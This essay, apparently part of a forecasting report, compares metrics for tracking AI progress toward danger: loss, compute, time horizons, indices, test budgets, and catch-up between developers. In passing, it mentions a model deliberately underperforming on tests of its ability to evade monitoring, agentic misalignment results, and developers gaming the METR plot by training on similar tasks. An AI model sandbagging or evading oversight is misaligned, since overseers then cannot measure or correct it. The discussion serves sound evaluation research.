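Anthropic's loss also falls over time, but Kaplan warns against comparing its level with OpenAI's. Each company tests its models on its own code. If one codebase were tidy and repetitive and the other full of one-off experiments, the same model would have a lower loss on the tidy one. Publishing either company's code as a shared test would not solve this, because the code would then end up in training data.

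Their tokenizers differ too. Suppose two models predict a file of code equally well, so the negative logarithms for the whole file add up to 270 for both. If one company's tokenizer cuts the file into 300 tokens, its model has a loss of 0.90 per token. If the other's cuts it into 360, its model has a loss of 0.75 and would seem to have passed the level at which OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics.

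Kaplan considers only the slopes comparable. Even slopes must be compared with some care, because splitting the same text into 20% more tokens lowers the slope by a sixth, just as it lowers the level. The ratio of a company's recent slope to its earlier one avoids this problem, so it would be meaningful to compare a sevenfold speed-up at OpenAI with, say, a twofold one elsewhere.

Both difficulties have known remedies. Testers can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, and Ivanov made a similar correction for the tokenizer. For a common test, he used text from after the models' knowledge cutoffs, which none of them could have seen in training. An outside evaluator could do the same for OpenAI and Anthropic if both gave it access to their raw models. Mowshowitz thinks comparison between companies can wait, since the trend within each family of models matters most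 at first. That is reasonable for tracking progress, but a common limit stated as a single number requires a common test.

### Kaplan's alternative

Instead of loss alone, Kaplan wants developers to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and other developers and keep working with outside evaluators who audit what it does. Kaplan's list partly addresses Mowshowitz's complaint, made a few days earlier, that Anthropic preferred tests of capability but had not named a concrete alternative to loss.

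The plan builds on Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that companies report the share of their AI research that AI carries out, how well they oversee AI agents, and how they allocate their computing power. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the measurements.

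Two of Kaplan's measures are much more closely related to his worry about uncontrolled self-improvement than loss is, but they are harder to estimate. A developer can calculate a loss in an afternoon, whereas METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate the acceleration in its models' progress, and the result still had a wide range. A model that is good at evading monitoring might also deliberately do badly when someone tests that skill. oaoage reports that Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and circumstantial and says there is not yet a solid science of alignment.

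### Loss as a clock

The published data suggest that loss would have been a poor guide to timing. A forecaster who started from o3's loss of 0.902 in April 2025 and assumed a fall of 0.022 a year would have expected a loss of 0.76 in the autumn of 2031. OpenAI's models reached that loss by November 2026, about five years earlier.

Before 2026, pretraining loss understated progress. Epoch AI found that from September 2024, reasoning models raised the record on its index by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. For more than a year of that period, OpenAI's loss was nearly flat apart from GPT-4.5. Loss then fell sharply in 2026 without a matching acceleration in the index. A flat loss curve is therefore not reassuring, but a sudden drop still warrants a closer look because it gives reinforcement learning a stronger model to start from.

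Pachocki's rule does not require anyone to forecast when danger will arrive, because a company that reached a limit would wait until its monitoring was good enough, however long that took. The rule does require that the dangerous ability appear only at losses below the limit. Better reinforcement learning makes that assumption less safe every year, because it lets developers get the same ability from a model with a higher loss. If solving open problems required a loss of 0.76 in 2026, it might require only 0.80 a year or two later, and a limit based on 2026 methods would then stop a company too late. Developers would have to keep moving the limit to higher losses. To know how far to move it, they would need the tests of finished models that Kaplan wants.

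## One gap between two models measured on every axis

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023 and GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, almost 29 months later. The names suggest the models are a full generation apart, so the gap between them is a natural unit for anyone who expects danger "one more generation away". Epoch AI compared this jump with the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, using the benchmarks that mattered most at the time of each release. It found dramatic gains in both, but noted that there is no single objective measure of long-term improvement.

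Suppose the best models of November 2026 serve as a warning, and AI becomes dangerous once it is as far beyond them as GPT-5 was beyond GPT-4. The time between the warning and the danger then depends on which metric the forecaster uses to measure that gap.

### The size of the gap

| Metric | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | $2 \times 10^{25}$ (estimate) | $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ (inferred) | 7-fold | Outside estimates; Ho and colleagues |
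| Effective compute (GPT-4 = 1) | 1 | 520 (estimate) | 520-fold | Ho and colleagues |
| 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes | 3.5 hours | 60-fold, or 3.5 hours | METR |
| Epoch index | 125.8 | 150.0 | 24.2 points | Epoch AI |
| Pretraining loss | – | – | 0.05 (from trend) | Cotra and Denain |

The compute figure for GPT-5 is the least certain in the table. Ho and colleagues' capability scores imply a 520-fold rise in effective compute over 2.4 years. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result sixfold each year, they account for a factor of about 74, which leaves a factor of seven for training compute. This assumes that GPT-5's methods were typical of leading models at the time. If methods improved only threefold a year, closer to the older estimate based on text prediction, a factor of 37 is left for training compute.

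Both time horizons come from METR's Time Horizon 1.1, which shows a 60-fold gap between the models, or 5.9 doublings. On the first version of the test, before METR changed the tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 2 hours 17 minutes, a 25-fold gap, or 4.7 doublings.

Epoch AI scores GPT-4 on its index at 125.8 for the March 2023 version and 121.9 for the June 2023 version, so the gap to GPT-5 is 24 or 28 points, depending on the version. The scores have wide, overlapping intervals, so they aren't good evidence that the June version was worse.

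The table's figure for loss, 0.053, is the trend of 0.022 a year multiplied by 2.4 years. The true gap may be much smaller if Mowshowitz is right that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the change of tokenizer could have hidden some improvement.

The table omits Elo ratings because the size of the Elo gap doesn't affect the lead time if ratings keep rising at the same average pace. A second gap of the same size would then take 29 months, like the first, whether it is 100 points or 300. This is true of any metric, so 29 months is a useful baseline for the results below.

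### The lead time on each axis

| Metric | Latest rate | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.3-fold a year | 20 months |
| Effective compute | 20-fold a year | 25 months |
| Time horizon, gap counted in doublings | One doubling every 3.6 months | 21 months |
| Time horizon, gap counted in hours | One doubling every 3.6 months | 13 days |
| Epoch index | 14 points a year | 21 months |
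| Pretraining loss | 0.156 a year | 4 months |
| Elo rating | Assumed unchanged since GPT-4 | 29 months |

The rate for training compute is the growth in the largest data centre's capacity. The rate for effective compute is that growth multiplied by six to account for progress in methods. The other rates are the latest trends from earlier sections.

Four of the answers lie between 20 and 25 months, but they aren't independent. Ho and colleagues calculate effective compute from benchmark scores, and the table's figure for GPT-5's training compute comes from their effective compute. Their capability score also closely tracks METR's time horizons. All four answers therefore rely heavily on GPT-5 having done much better than GPT-4 on tests of reasoning and code.

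Effective compute should give exactly the same estimate as the Epoch index, since in Ho and colleagues' model it is the capability score in different units. It gives 25 months instead of 21 because its growth rate, 20-fold a year, comes from separate estimates for hardware and methods. At the same growth rate, the AI Futures Project's 10,000-fold gap would give 37 months.

The 20-month estimate for training compute assumes that training runs grow as fast as data centres. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations makes this doubtful. With a 37-fold gap between the models, the estimate would be three years.

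Even the index's estimate of 21 months is imprecise. Uncertainty in GPT-4's score alone means the lead time could be anywhere from 15 to 30 months, and using the June 2023 version of GPT-4 gives two years.

### Differences that come from the scale

The two answers for the time horizon use the same models, the same test and the same forecast of future horizons. In November 2026 the best models had a horizon of about 40 hours. Adding the gap in hours puts danger at 43.5 hours, which is an eighth of a doubling, or 13 days, away. Multiplying by 60 instead puts danger at about 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work, which is 21 months away. The difference comes entirely from whether the gap is measured on a linear or a logarithmic scale.

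A forecaster who also drew the trend as a straight line in hours would make a different mistake. The horizon rose from 3.5 hours to about 40 in the 15 months after GPT-5, or 2.4 hours a month. At that pace it would take more than 80 years to reach 2,400 hours. Measuring in hours can therefore make danger seem days away or generations away, depending on whether the forecaster uses hours to place the danger level or to extend the trend. (METR changed its tasks during those 15 months, so the monthly figure is rough, but no plausible correction would rescue the forecast.)

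The spacing of points has a smaller, less noticeable effect on the Epoch index. Suppose each point represents 0.5% more capability than the one below it. The next gap, starting from the current record of 174, would lie about 48 points higher on the scale than the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Because points are larger there, 19 of them would equal the 24 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the lead time would fall to 17 months. If each point instead represents 0.5% less than the one below it, the next gap would take 31 points and 27 months. Both estimates assume that the published index keeps rising by 14 points a year.

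### Differences that come from the pace

Measured by loss, the gap between the two models is four months because loss fell faster after early 2026. At the rate from 2022 to early 2026, the same 0.053 drop would take 29 months.

How long the new pace will last is disputed. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was catching up after two years of failing to scale up pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, close to the bend in the loss curve, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the methods it had accumulated, and quickly trained larger models on computing power it already had. gw calls this the default explanation to beat but doesn't claim it is certain.

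If gw is right, a forecaster should not extend the recent rate for long. Loss fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for the best models of late 2026, or roughly 0.05 a year on average. At that rate, another fall of 0.053 would take about a year. This is a reasonable middle estimate if the slow years and the fast months are part of one longer trend, but it is too long if OpenAI has found methods that will keep working.

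The difference between loss and the Epoch index comes partly from spacing and pace, and partly from loss leaving out what GPT-5 gained after pretraining. This omission makes the gap in loss small compared with the gap in ability. If the gap in loss was only 0.01, as is possible on Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, the lead time at the 2026 rate would be about three weeks. Three weeks would be a poor forecast of when AI will next improve as much as it did between GPT-4 and GPT-5, because loss barely registered that improvement.

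### The accelerations of 2026 side by side

| Metric | Models covered | Earlier pace | Later pace | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | OpenAI | 0.022 a year, 2022 to early 2026 | 0.156 a year since February 2026 | 7.1 |
| AECI | Anthropic | About 15 points a year, March 2024 to October 2025 | 29 points a year since October 2025 | 1.9 |
| Time horizon | Best from any company | One doubling every 196 days since 2019 | One doubling every 3.6 months in November 2026 | 1.8 |

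The last two speed-ups are nearly equal, but they are measured against different baselines. METR's baseline for AECI covers 19 months of recent progress at one company, while the baseline for the time horizon begins in 2019. The horizon is growing only 1.2 times as fast as its trend since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, and slightly slower than the trend METR found when it counted from 2024, a doubling every 89 days.

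Techkoll reports that METR now estimates a four- to tenfold speed-up in the decline of OpenAI's loss, depending on how it fits the trend. That range gives a lead time of about 3 to 7 months for the pair of models. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. METR thinks the change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A large speed-up can therefore reflect slow earlier progress as much as fast recent progress.

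Progress sped up sevenfold when measured by loss but less than twofold when measured by AECI. The spacing of the axes cannot explain this difference, because respacing an axis does not change the ratio of the speeds before and after a sudden bend. The difference must come from the companies, the periods, or what each metric measures.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with later additions) argues that the trend in the Epoch index depends heavily on which company's models are measured. The rate of improvement of OpenAI's models roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The rate for Anthropic's models did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. The best score from any company tracked OpenAI's models after the first change and Anthropic's after the second, so the industry as a whole never improved at four times its original rate. nostalgebraist suggests that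 Anthropic's acceleration may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

Reinforcement learning does not easily explain the timing of the change in AECI, because Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about eight months earlier, in February 2025. The company might, however, have used reinforcement learning on a much larger scale only later. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. The two explanations imply different lead times, because a new training method can double the pace once, whereas AI that speeds up its own development could double it again.

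The estimated time left also depends on whether AECI's acceleration includes a one-off jump. dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) redrew METR's chart and found that the data fit a jump when Anthropic's largest model family, Mythos, arrived and then growth 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump brings every later danger date forward by the same amount, while faster growth brings distant dates forward by more. A forecaster who mistook part of a jump for faster growth would underestimate the time left, and the error would be larger for more distant dates.

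The indices also test different skills. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps by itself, while mathematics mainly determines the top scores on Epoch's index. He would watch Anthropic's index most closely because coding agents matter more for speeding up AI research. If his guess is right, 1.9 is a better estimate of progress towards automated research than of progress in general.

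### Whether weaker models catch up

The choice of metric also affects estimates of how long a dangerous ability will stay in the hands of a few companies. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare two developers. The weaker one spends a constant amount on training, so its effective compute grows only through better chips and methods, by a factor $a$ each year. The leading one also spends more every year, so its effective compute grows by a larger factor, $b$. If both start at $C_0$ and a metric $P$ converts effective compute into performance, the weaker developer catches up in the long run when

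$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left[ P(b^t C_0) - P(a^t C_0) \right] = 0$$

for every $b > a > 1$ and every starting value $C_0$. Fogelson and colleagues prove that this always happens if $P$ has an upper limit. Both developers approach the limit, so the gap between them must vanish. If $P$ has no upper limit, and its growth is regular enough, the gap vanishes only if $P$ grows more slowly than $\log \log C$.

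The double logarithm is the boundary because both quantities grow exponentially, as $b^t C_0$ and $a^t C_0$. Their logarithms are straight lines with different slopes, which keep moving apart. Taking a second logarithm makes the difference constant, at $\log(\log b / \log a)$. The gap closes on any metric that grows more slowly than the double logarithm.

One of their examples compares accuracy on a test with the number of "nines" of reliability, where 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. In their model, once errors are rare, the error rate falls as a power of effective compute. Suppose both developers start with 90% accuracy, and the leader's error rate halves every year while the weaker developer's takes two years to halve.

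| Year | Leader's accuracy | Weaker developer's accuracy | Gap in accuracy | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 1 |
| 2 | 97.5% | 95% | 2.5 points | 2 |
| 4 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 1.9 points | 4 |
| 8 | 99.96% | 99.4% | 0.6 points | 16 |

After the second year, the weaker developer is catching up in accuracy but falling further behind in reliability. The difference between failing once in 160 tasks and once in 2,560 may not matter to someone who checks an AI's work every few hours, but it will matter a lot to someone who wants the AI to complete a thousand steps without an error.

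Loss and ordinary benchmarks have limits, so gaps on them eventually close. Time horizons have no upper limit, and Fogelson and colleagues treat them as rising with a power of compute, so the gap keeps growing. The capability score behind the Epoch index rises with the logarithm of compute, which is also fast enough to keep the gap from closing. A government that expected dangerous abilities to spread would prepare to regulate many developers, while one that expected them to stay concentrated could focus on a few, and each could cite a standard metric to support its plan.

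The same problem affects measures of safety. Fogelson and colleagues consider a model whose rate of misbehaviour on a test falls while the harm from each incident grows. If each year the rate halves but the harm per incident triples, expected harm rises by half each year while the test score steadily improves.

These results describe the distant future and don't show how soon a gap will start to close. A more useful measure of lead time is the delay between the leader reaching a level and the weaker developer reaching it. In the example, the leader reaches 97.5% after two years and the weaker developer after four. The leader reaches 99.4% after four years and the weaker developer after eight, so the delay doubles from two years to four. Expressing the levels in nines doesn't change these dates. Someone who knows which level is dangerous can therefore estimate when weaker developers will reach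 it without choosing between accuracy and nines.

### Converting one axis into another

Forecasters often have a warning on one metric and a danger level on another, so they need to convert between the two. Comparing these two models gives a fairly good conversion between the Epoch index and the time horizon. The models are 24.2 points apart on the index and 5.9 doublings apart on the time horizon, or about 4.1 points per doubling. If the index rises 14 points a year, the horizon should double every 3.5 months, almost exactly METR's latest figure of 3.6. This is why both metrics gave a lead time of 21 months.

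The number of index points gained for a given fall in loss is much less stable. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, OpenAI's models gained 24 points while loss fell by 0.05 at most, if the trend is a fair guide. In the next 15 months they gained roughly another 24 points, but loss fell by about 0.14. At the earlier rate, that fall would have implied a gain of more than 60 points. Ivanov's result for open-weight models suggests that the rate continues to drift. At equal loss, their index scores would rise by 17 points in 29 months, about two thirds of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

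Compute converts to capability even less well. According to the inferred figure in the table, GPT-5 used more compute than most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Estimating capability from compute would therefore place most of those models below GPT-5, although some of them advanced the frontier.

Costa's audit shows that there is little public data for checking such conversions. All 26 systems with a METR time horizon are closed, while most of those with a compute estimate are open-weight, so only seven of the 62 systems have both. Costa can fit a line to these seven, but they come from a short period, and the line cannot separate the effect of compute from the effects of better methods, more output or different testing.

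The missing figures are also unlikely to be missing at random. Companies decide whether to disclose compute, and the leading ones have disclosed less over time. If the undisclosed models reached their abilities with unusually little compute, as Anthropic's seem to have done, a conversion fitted to the disclosed models would overestimate the compute that dangerous abilities need. A government that based a compute threshold on it would set the threshold too high.

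Even the two versions of METR's test need a conversion. Costa estimates that one doubling on the old version equals about 1.2 doublings on the new one, and the estimate stays between 1.13 and 1.28 when he leaves out any one of the seven systems tested on both versions. The ratio would be 1 if the new version lengthened every horizon by the same factor. With Costa's ratio, the 4.7 doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the old test become 5.6 on the new one, or 4.8 to 6.5 using his 95% interval. At 3.6 months per doubling, that range puts the lead time at 17 to 23 months, before allowing for any other source of error.

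Whether two tests seem to share a scale can depend on how their scores are expressed. Costa compared six systems' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. In raw percentages, each point of difference between systems on MMLU matched about 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro. When he converted the percentages to log-odds, as the logistic curve behind the Epoch index does, the ratio was 0.98, which means the two sets of scores differed by a roughly constant amount. With logarithms of the scores, the ratio was nearly 2. MMLU-Pro also demands more reasoning, so even a ratio of exactly 1 would not show that the two exams measure the same ability.

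More forecasts based on the same data would not help much. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 supplied 52 of the 71 main quantitative results in the audit, so forecasts that agree may share the errors of one set of tasks. Costa recommends that whenever testers revise a test, they run both the old and new versions on a planned group of systems that range from weak to strong and come from different developers. They would need about 31 systems to reliably detect a 10% difference in the size of a doubling between METR's two versions, if the results were as noisy as those from the present seven.

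## Which metric tracks danger best

A metric can rank models correctly and still reveal danger too late, or not at all. To show how close dangerous AI is, a metric should rise with the ability to do harm, give early readings, stay comparable over the years and be hard to game. It should also be anchored to something outside AI, such as an hour of skilled work, so that people can understand what a given value means.

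Whether a metric rises with the ability to do harm is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. Nguyen and Fithian provide diagnostic plots for judging the construct validity of time horizons and recommend reading the horizons alongside these plots, especially as tests include longer tasks.

The metrics differ most in how early they are available. Compute and loss are available before a model is finished, whereas measuring a time horizon requires a working model and about 1,000 test runs. METR says this measurement usually takes at least one to two weeks.

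A developer can game a metric without cheating, by training its model on the kinds of tasks the metric uses. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of METR's tasks come from a collection with public descriptions of each task. According to the essay, early versions of the chart had only six tasks between two and four hours long, mostly cybersecurity contests, so training on such contests could raise a model's horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six, and the essay suggests this was because developers were then wary of teaching models to hack. If so, training a model to hack would have raised both its horizon and the danger it posed.

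| Metric | Rises with ability to do harm | Early reading | Comparable over time | Hard to game | External anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Weak: better methods need less of it | Strong: known before training | Strong: a count of operations | Medium: chips leave records, but distillation escapes the count | Weak: no count marks a danger |
| Effective compute | Medium: includes better methods | Medium: developers can project it from earlier models | Weak: relies on imaginary runs with old methods | Weak: developers choose which results to use | Weak: no value marks a danger |
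| Time horizon | Medium: covers long projects, mostly in software | Weak: needs a working model | Medium: new tasks change old results | Medium: developers can train on similar tasks | Strong: hours of human work |
| Epoch index | Medium: broad, but mostly mathematics and coding | Weak: needs many test results | Medium: the mix of tests changes | Medium: a model must do well on many tests | Weak: no score has a meaning outside AI |
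| Elo rating | Weak for chatbot votes, strong for contests between attackers and defenders | Weak: needs many contests | Weak: depends on the opponents | Weak for chatbot votes: companies can submit many versions | Medium: odds of winning, but only against rated opponents |
| Pretraining loss | Weak: leaves out reinforcement learning | Strong: available during training | Medium: needs the same text and a correction for tokenizers | Weak: developers can shift it without changing ability | Weak: no level marks a danger |

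These ratings are judgements based on the evidence for each metric, and none of the six is strong on every criterion. Compute and loss can be measured earliest but are the least closely connected with harm. This trade-off is hard to avoid, because developers have to take early measurements before they can test what the finished model can do.

### General scores and specific abilities

A general metric can warn of a particular danger only if models that score higher on it are also better at the dangerous task. Researchers can check this by ranking the same models on both and calculating the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Few of these comparisons involve dangerous abilities, so much of the evidence comes from harmless abilities.

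*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a test in which models forecast events in simulated worlds, reports a correlation of 0.86 between forecasting skill and the Epoch index across 24 models (95% interval 0.69 to 0.93). Forecasting skill was measured by a combined score from nine measures, which cancels some of the noise in each.

The choice of general metric makes a large difference. *SimBench* (2025) tests how well models simulate human behaviour, a skill that might help with manipulation. Scores on MMLU-Pro, the academic exam, were closely related to this skill. Chatbot Arena ratings were less closely related to it, and scores on a mathematics contest were the least related.

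*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared about 20 models' average scores on two academic exams, MMLU and GPQA, with their behavior in other tests. Models with higher exam scores completed more tasks but behaved less safely on a test of agentic misalignment, meaning harmful actions that a model takes of its own accord. Exam scores were almost unrelated to whether models resisted jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to talk them out of their safety rules.

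| General metric | Outcome | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch index | Forecasting in simulated worlds | 0.86 | 84% |
| MMLU-Pro | Simulating human behaviour | 0.94 | 89% |
| Chatbot Arena rating | Simulating human behaviour | 0.71 | 75% |
| Mathematics contest | Simulating human behaviour | 0.48 | 66% |
| Academic exams | Completing tasks | 0.60 | 71% |
| Academic exams | Safe behaviour on the misalignment test | −0.44 | 35% |
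| Academic exams | Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 | 53% |

The last column is the chance that, of two models picked at random, the one with the higher general score also does better on the outcome. A coin toss would give 50%. (The conversion assumes that both scores follow a normal distribution. The *SimBench* correlations compare the scores themselves and the others compare ranks, which the conversion takes into account.)

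These correlations are probably weaker among the leading models, which matter most for a warning, because a wide range of models includes many easy comparisons between a strong model and a weak one. If the relationship is equally noisy at every level, a correlation of 0.86 falls to about 0.64 among models whose scores are half as spread out, and to 0.39 among those a quarter as spread out. Similarly, *ForecastBench-Sim* separates strong models from weak ones but leaves the rank of any single model uncertain.

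Even a correlation of 1 between a metric and a dangerous ability would only establish how models rank, not the score at which the ability appears. Correlations across models of different ages can also mislead, because any two abilities that improve over time will be correlated even if neither helps to predict the other's next advance.

The evidence on cyberattacks is closer to a real danger but harder to interpret. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audited cybersecurity tests for language models and found that most of 23 tasks separated strong models from weak ones along a single dominant axis rather than by distinct skills. This makes it easier to summarise cyber test results with one number, but adding more such tests may reveal little about specific threats. Scores also depended on how evaluators ran the tests. The audit checked 120 combinations of a benchmark and a possible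 fault, and found problems in 34.

Chatbot ratings predicted scores on the Cybench exercises only roughly, and even high scores on cyber tests don't necessarily mean that attacks on real targets would succeed. In each of ExploitGym's 898 cases, for instance, an agent is given an input that triggers a flaw in a program and must build a working attack. A real attacker would also have to choose a target, find a way in and avoid detection. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) concludes that tests of this kind define cyberattack capability in an AI but do not estimate the risk of autonomous attacks in the real world. Risk also depends on safeguards, and the paper describes one evaluation that ran without the safety filters used in the developer's products.

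### From test scores to real work

A harmful project is a kind of work, so how AI performs in ordinary jobs gives some idea of how well test scores predict its ability to do one. Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch index into time horizons and compared them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the same models at 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

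For the best models on September 1, 2026, Naam's conversion gave a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about 9 minutes.

Part of the larger gap comes from the conversion. In November, METR found a horizon of 40 hours at 50% success. If the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons is the same as GPT-5's, that corresponds to about 7 hours at 80%, roughly a quarter of Naam's 26.7 hours. Seven hours is still about 36 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so METR's direct measurements support a gap close to Naam's smaller figure.

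OpenAI also acknowledges that its models did worse on tasks assigned by employees than on METR's original tasks, which were easier and more verifiable, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People disagree about what this means. METR expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a 36-fold gap does not contradict its chart.

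The gap appears smaller at 50% success. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), a news report on OpenAI's data, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. That suggests a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, about one-seventeenth of the horizon METR measured.

One explanation, which Naam discusses as an objection, is that some workplace tasks are impossible. If nobody could complete 15% of the tasks as assigned, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On GPT-5's curve, this would cut the 80% horizon by a factor of 5.5. If 19% of tasks were impossible, the factor would be about 40, enough to explain the whole gap. The 50% horizon would fall by a factor of only 1.8 in that case, so it is a safer basis for comparing tests with real work.

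Other objections are that the Epoch index may be the wrong metric to convert and that Anthropic's models may be far ahead of those in the data. The second is hard to check because Anthropic has published less about its internal use of AI than OpenAI has.

The definition of success matters too, because an AI can be useful on a project lasting several days while rarely finishing one alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But The Rundown AI notes that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, and that the success charts leave out uncertain outcomes.

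Results also vary widely within one company. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). On GPT-5's curve, success rates that far apart would correspond to a 20-fold difference in task length, which a single time horizon for "research" hides.

A forecaster could correct for a constant gap between tests and work by adding a fixed delay, which would be about 18 months for a 33-fold gap at METR's latest doubling rate. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from tests predict. If this continues, test results will become a steadily worse guide to work inside AI companies. However, four months is a short time, and an 80% horizon is sensitive to small changes in the share of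 impossible tasks.

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

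Successes rose more than 16-fold while failures fell by 40%, so whether this is explosive growth depends on which of the two is measured. Either way, AI can now do a large share of the projects, almost all of which it failed a year earlier. Fable 5.2 is only 5 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the Epoch index, yet it completed about twice as many projects to a professional standard. Freelance projects come with instructions an outsider can follow, so they may suit AI better than tasks that depend on knowing a company's code and plans. That would make the two sets of workplace evidence compatible.

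### Tasks that require judgment

Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks whose answers a computer cannot check, such as choosing a research direction, where success may take months to recognise. A metric built from checkable tasks could therefore overstate progress towards automated AI research.

METR's November 2026 update included some tasks without automatic checks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

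The models are improving at these tasks as well. METR describes newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and models from a year earlier as "clearly below" it. The bar must be lower than being useful to METR's staff, or the two findings would conflict. These labels rank the models but don't measure the gaps between them, so a forecaster cannot use them to calculate when a model will design a test as well as an expert.

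Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. In the update's title, Kinniment and colleagues describe the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". Timing people is part of the problem. Having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, and METR would still lack a reliable way to mark answers that require judgment.

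Success on checkable tasks is probably a better guide to the danger of AI attacks on computer networks than to the danger of fully automated research. An AI attacking a network gets clear feedback because it either gains access or does not, whereas research requires deciding which of many plausible experiments is worth running.

### What a larger budget buys

Testers usually give each model a fixed budget of money, time or tokens and report a single score. In a July 2026 review of capability metrics, METR considers this adequate if scores level off at a fairly low budget. If they keep rising, the reported score understates what a well-funded attacker could achieve with the same model.

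The review cites AlphaCode, an early AI system for programming contests. It solved almost no problems on the first attempt, over 15% with 1,000 attempts per problem, and over 30% with a million. If every attempt at every problem were equally likely to succeed, a system that solved 15% of problems with 1,000 attempts would solve nearly all of them with a million. AlphaCode improved much less than that because some problems were nearly impossible for it.

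Retrying helps most when an automatic check can identify a correct answer. In research that METR quotes, common methods of choosing among answers without such a check stopped improving after several hundred attempts. Spending on more attempts may therefore add more to the danger from cyberattacks than to the danger from pathogens, because testing instructions for making a pathogen requires slow laboratory experiments.

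Budgets in tests can be far below what serious users spend. The UK AI Security Institute limited models to 2.5 million tokens in one set of tests because the models' success rates without the limit were too high to calculate time horizons. The limit made it possible to compare models, but the results no longer showed how much the models could do. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents.

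A simple model shows how the budget affects lead time. Suppose a test score $S$ rises by $g$ points a year as models improve and by $c$ points for each tenfold increase in spending $x$:

$$S = a + gt + c\log_{10} x$$

An attacker who spends $m$ times the test budget reaches any given score earlier than the tests indicate, by

$$\frac{c}{g}\log_{10} m \text{ years}$$

If scores rise by 20 points a year and by 10 points for each tenfold increase in spending, an attacker with 100 times the test budget is a year ahead of the published results. If developers reported scores at several budgets, forecasters could estimate how much scores rise with spending and correct for this.

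The formula treats money and better models as interchangeable, which is only partly true. METR quotes McFadyen and colleagues, who found that the gains between generations of models came mainly from completing more tasks and doing so more reliably, not from greater efficiency. In a study of multi-step cyberattacks, Folkerts and colleagues found that newer models probably both used tokens more efficiently and had deeper specialist skills. An attacker with an old model may therefore be unable to match what a newer model can do, even by spending more.

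METR's "expenditure horizon", which Cunningham and colleagues introduced in July 2026, brings spending into the metric. It is the largest budget at which an AI does at least as well as a person with the same budget:

$$x^* = \sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\}$$

$s_A(x)$ is the AI's score and $s_H(x)$ is the person's score when each can spend $x$. Agents often make quick progress and then level off, while people start more slowly and keep improving.

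In an invented example, an AI scores 30 points with $100 and gains 5 points each time the budget doubles. A person scores 10 points with $100 and gains 10 points per doubling. Both score 50 points after four doublings, so the expenditure horizon is $1,600. An attacker with less than that would do better using the AI than hiring the person.

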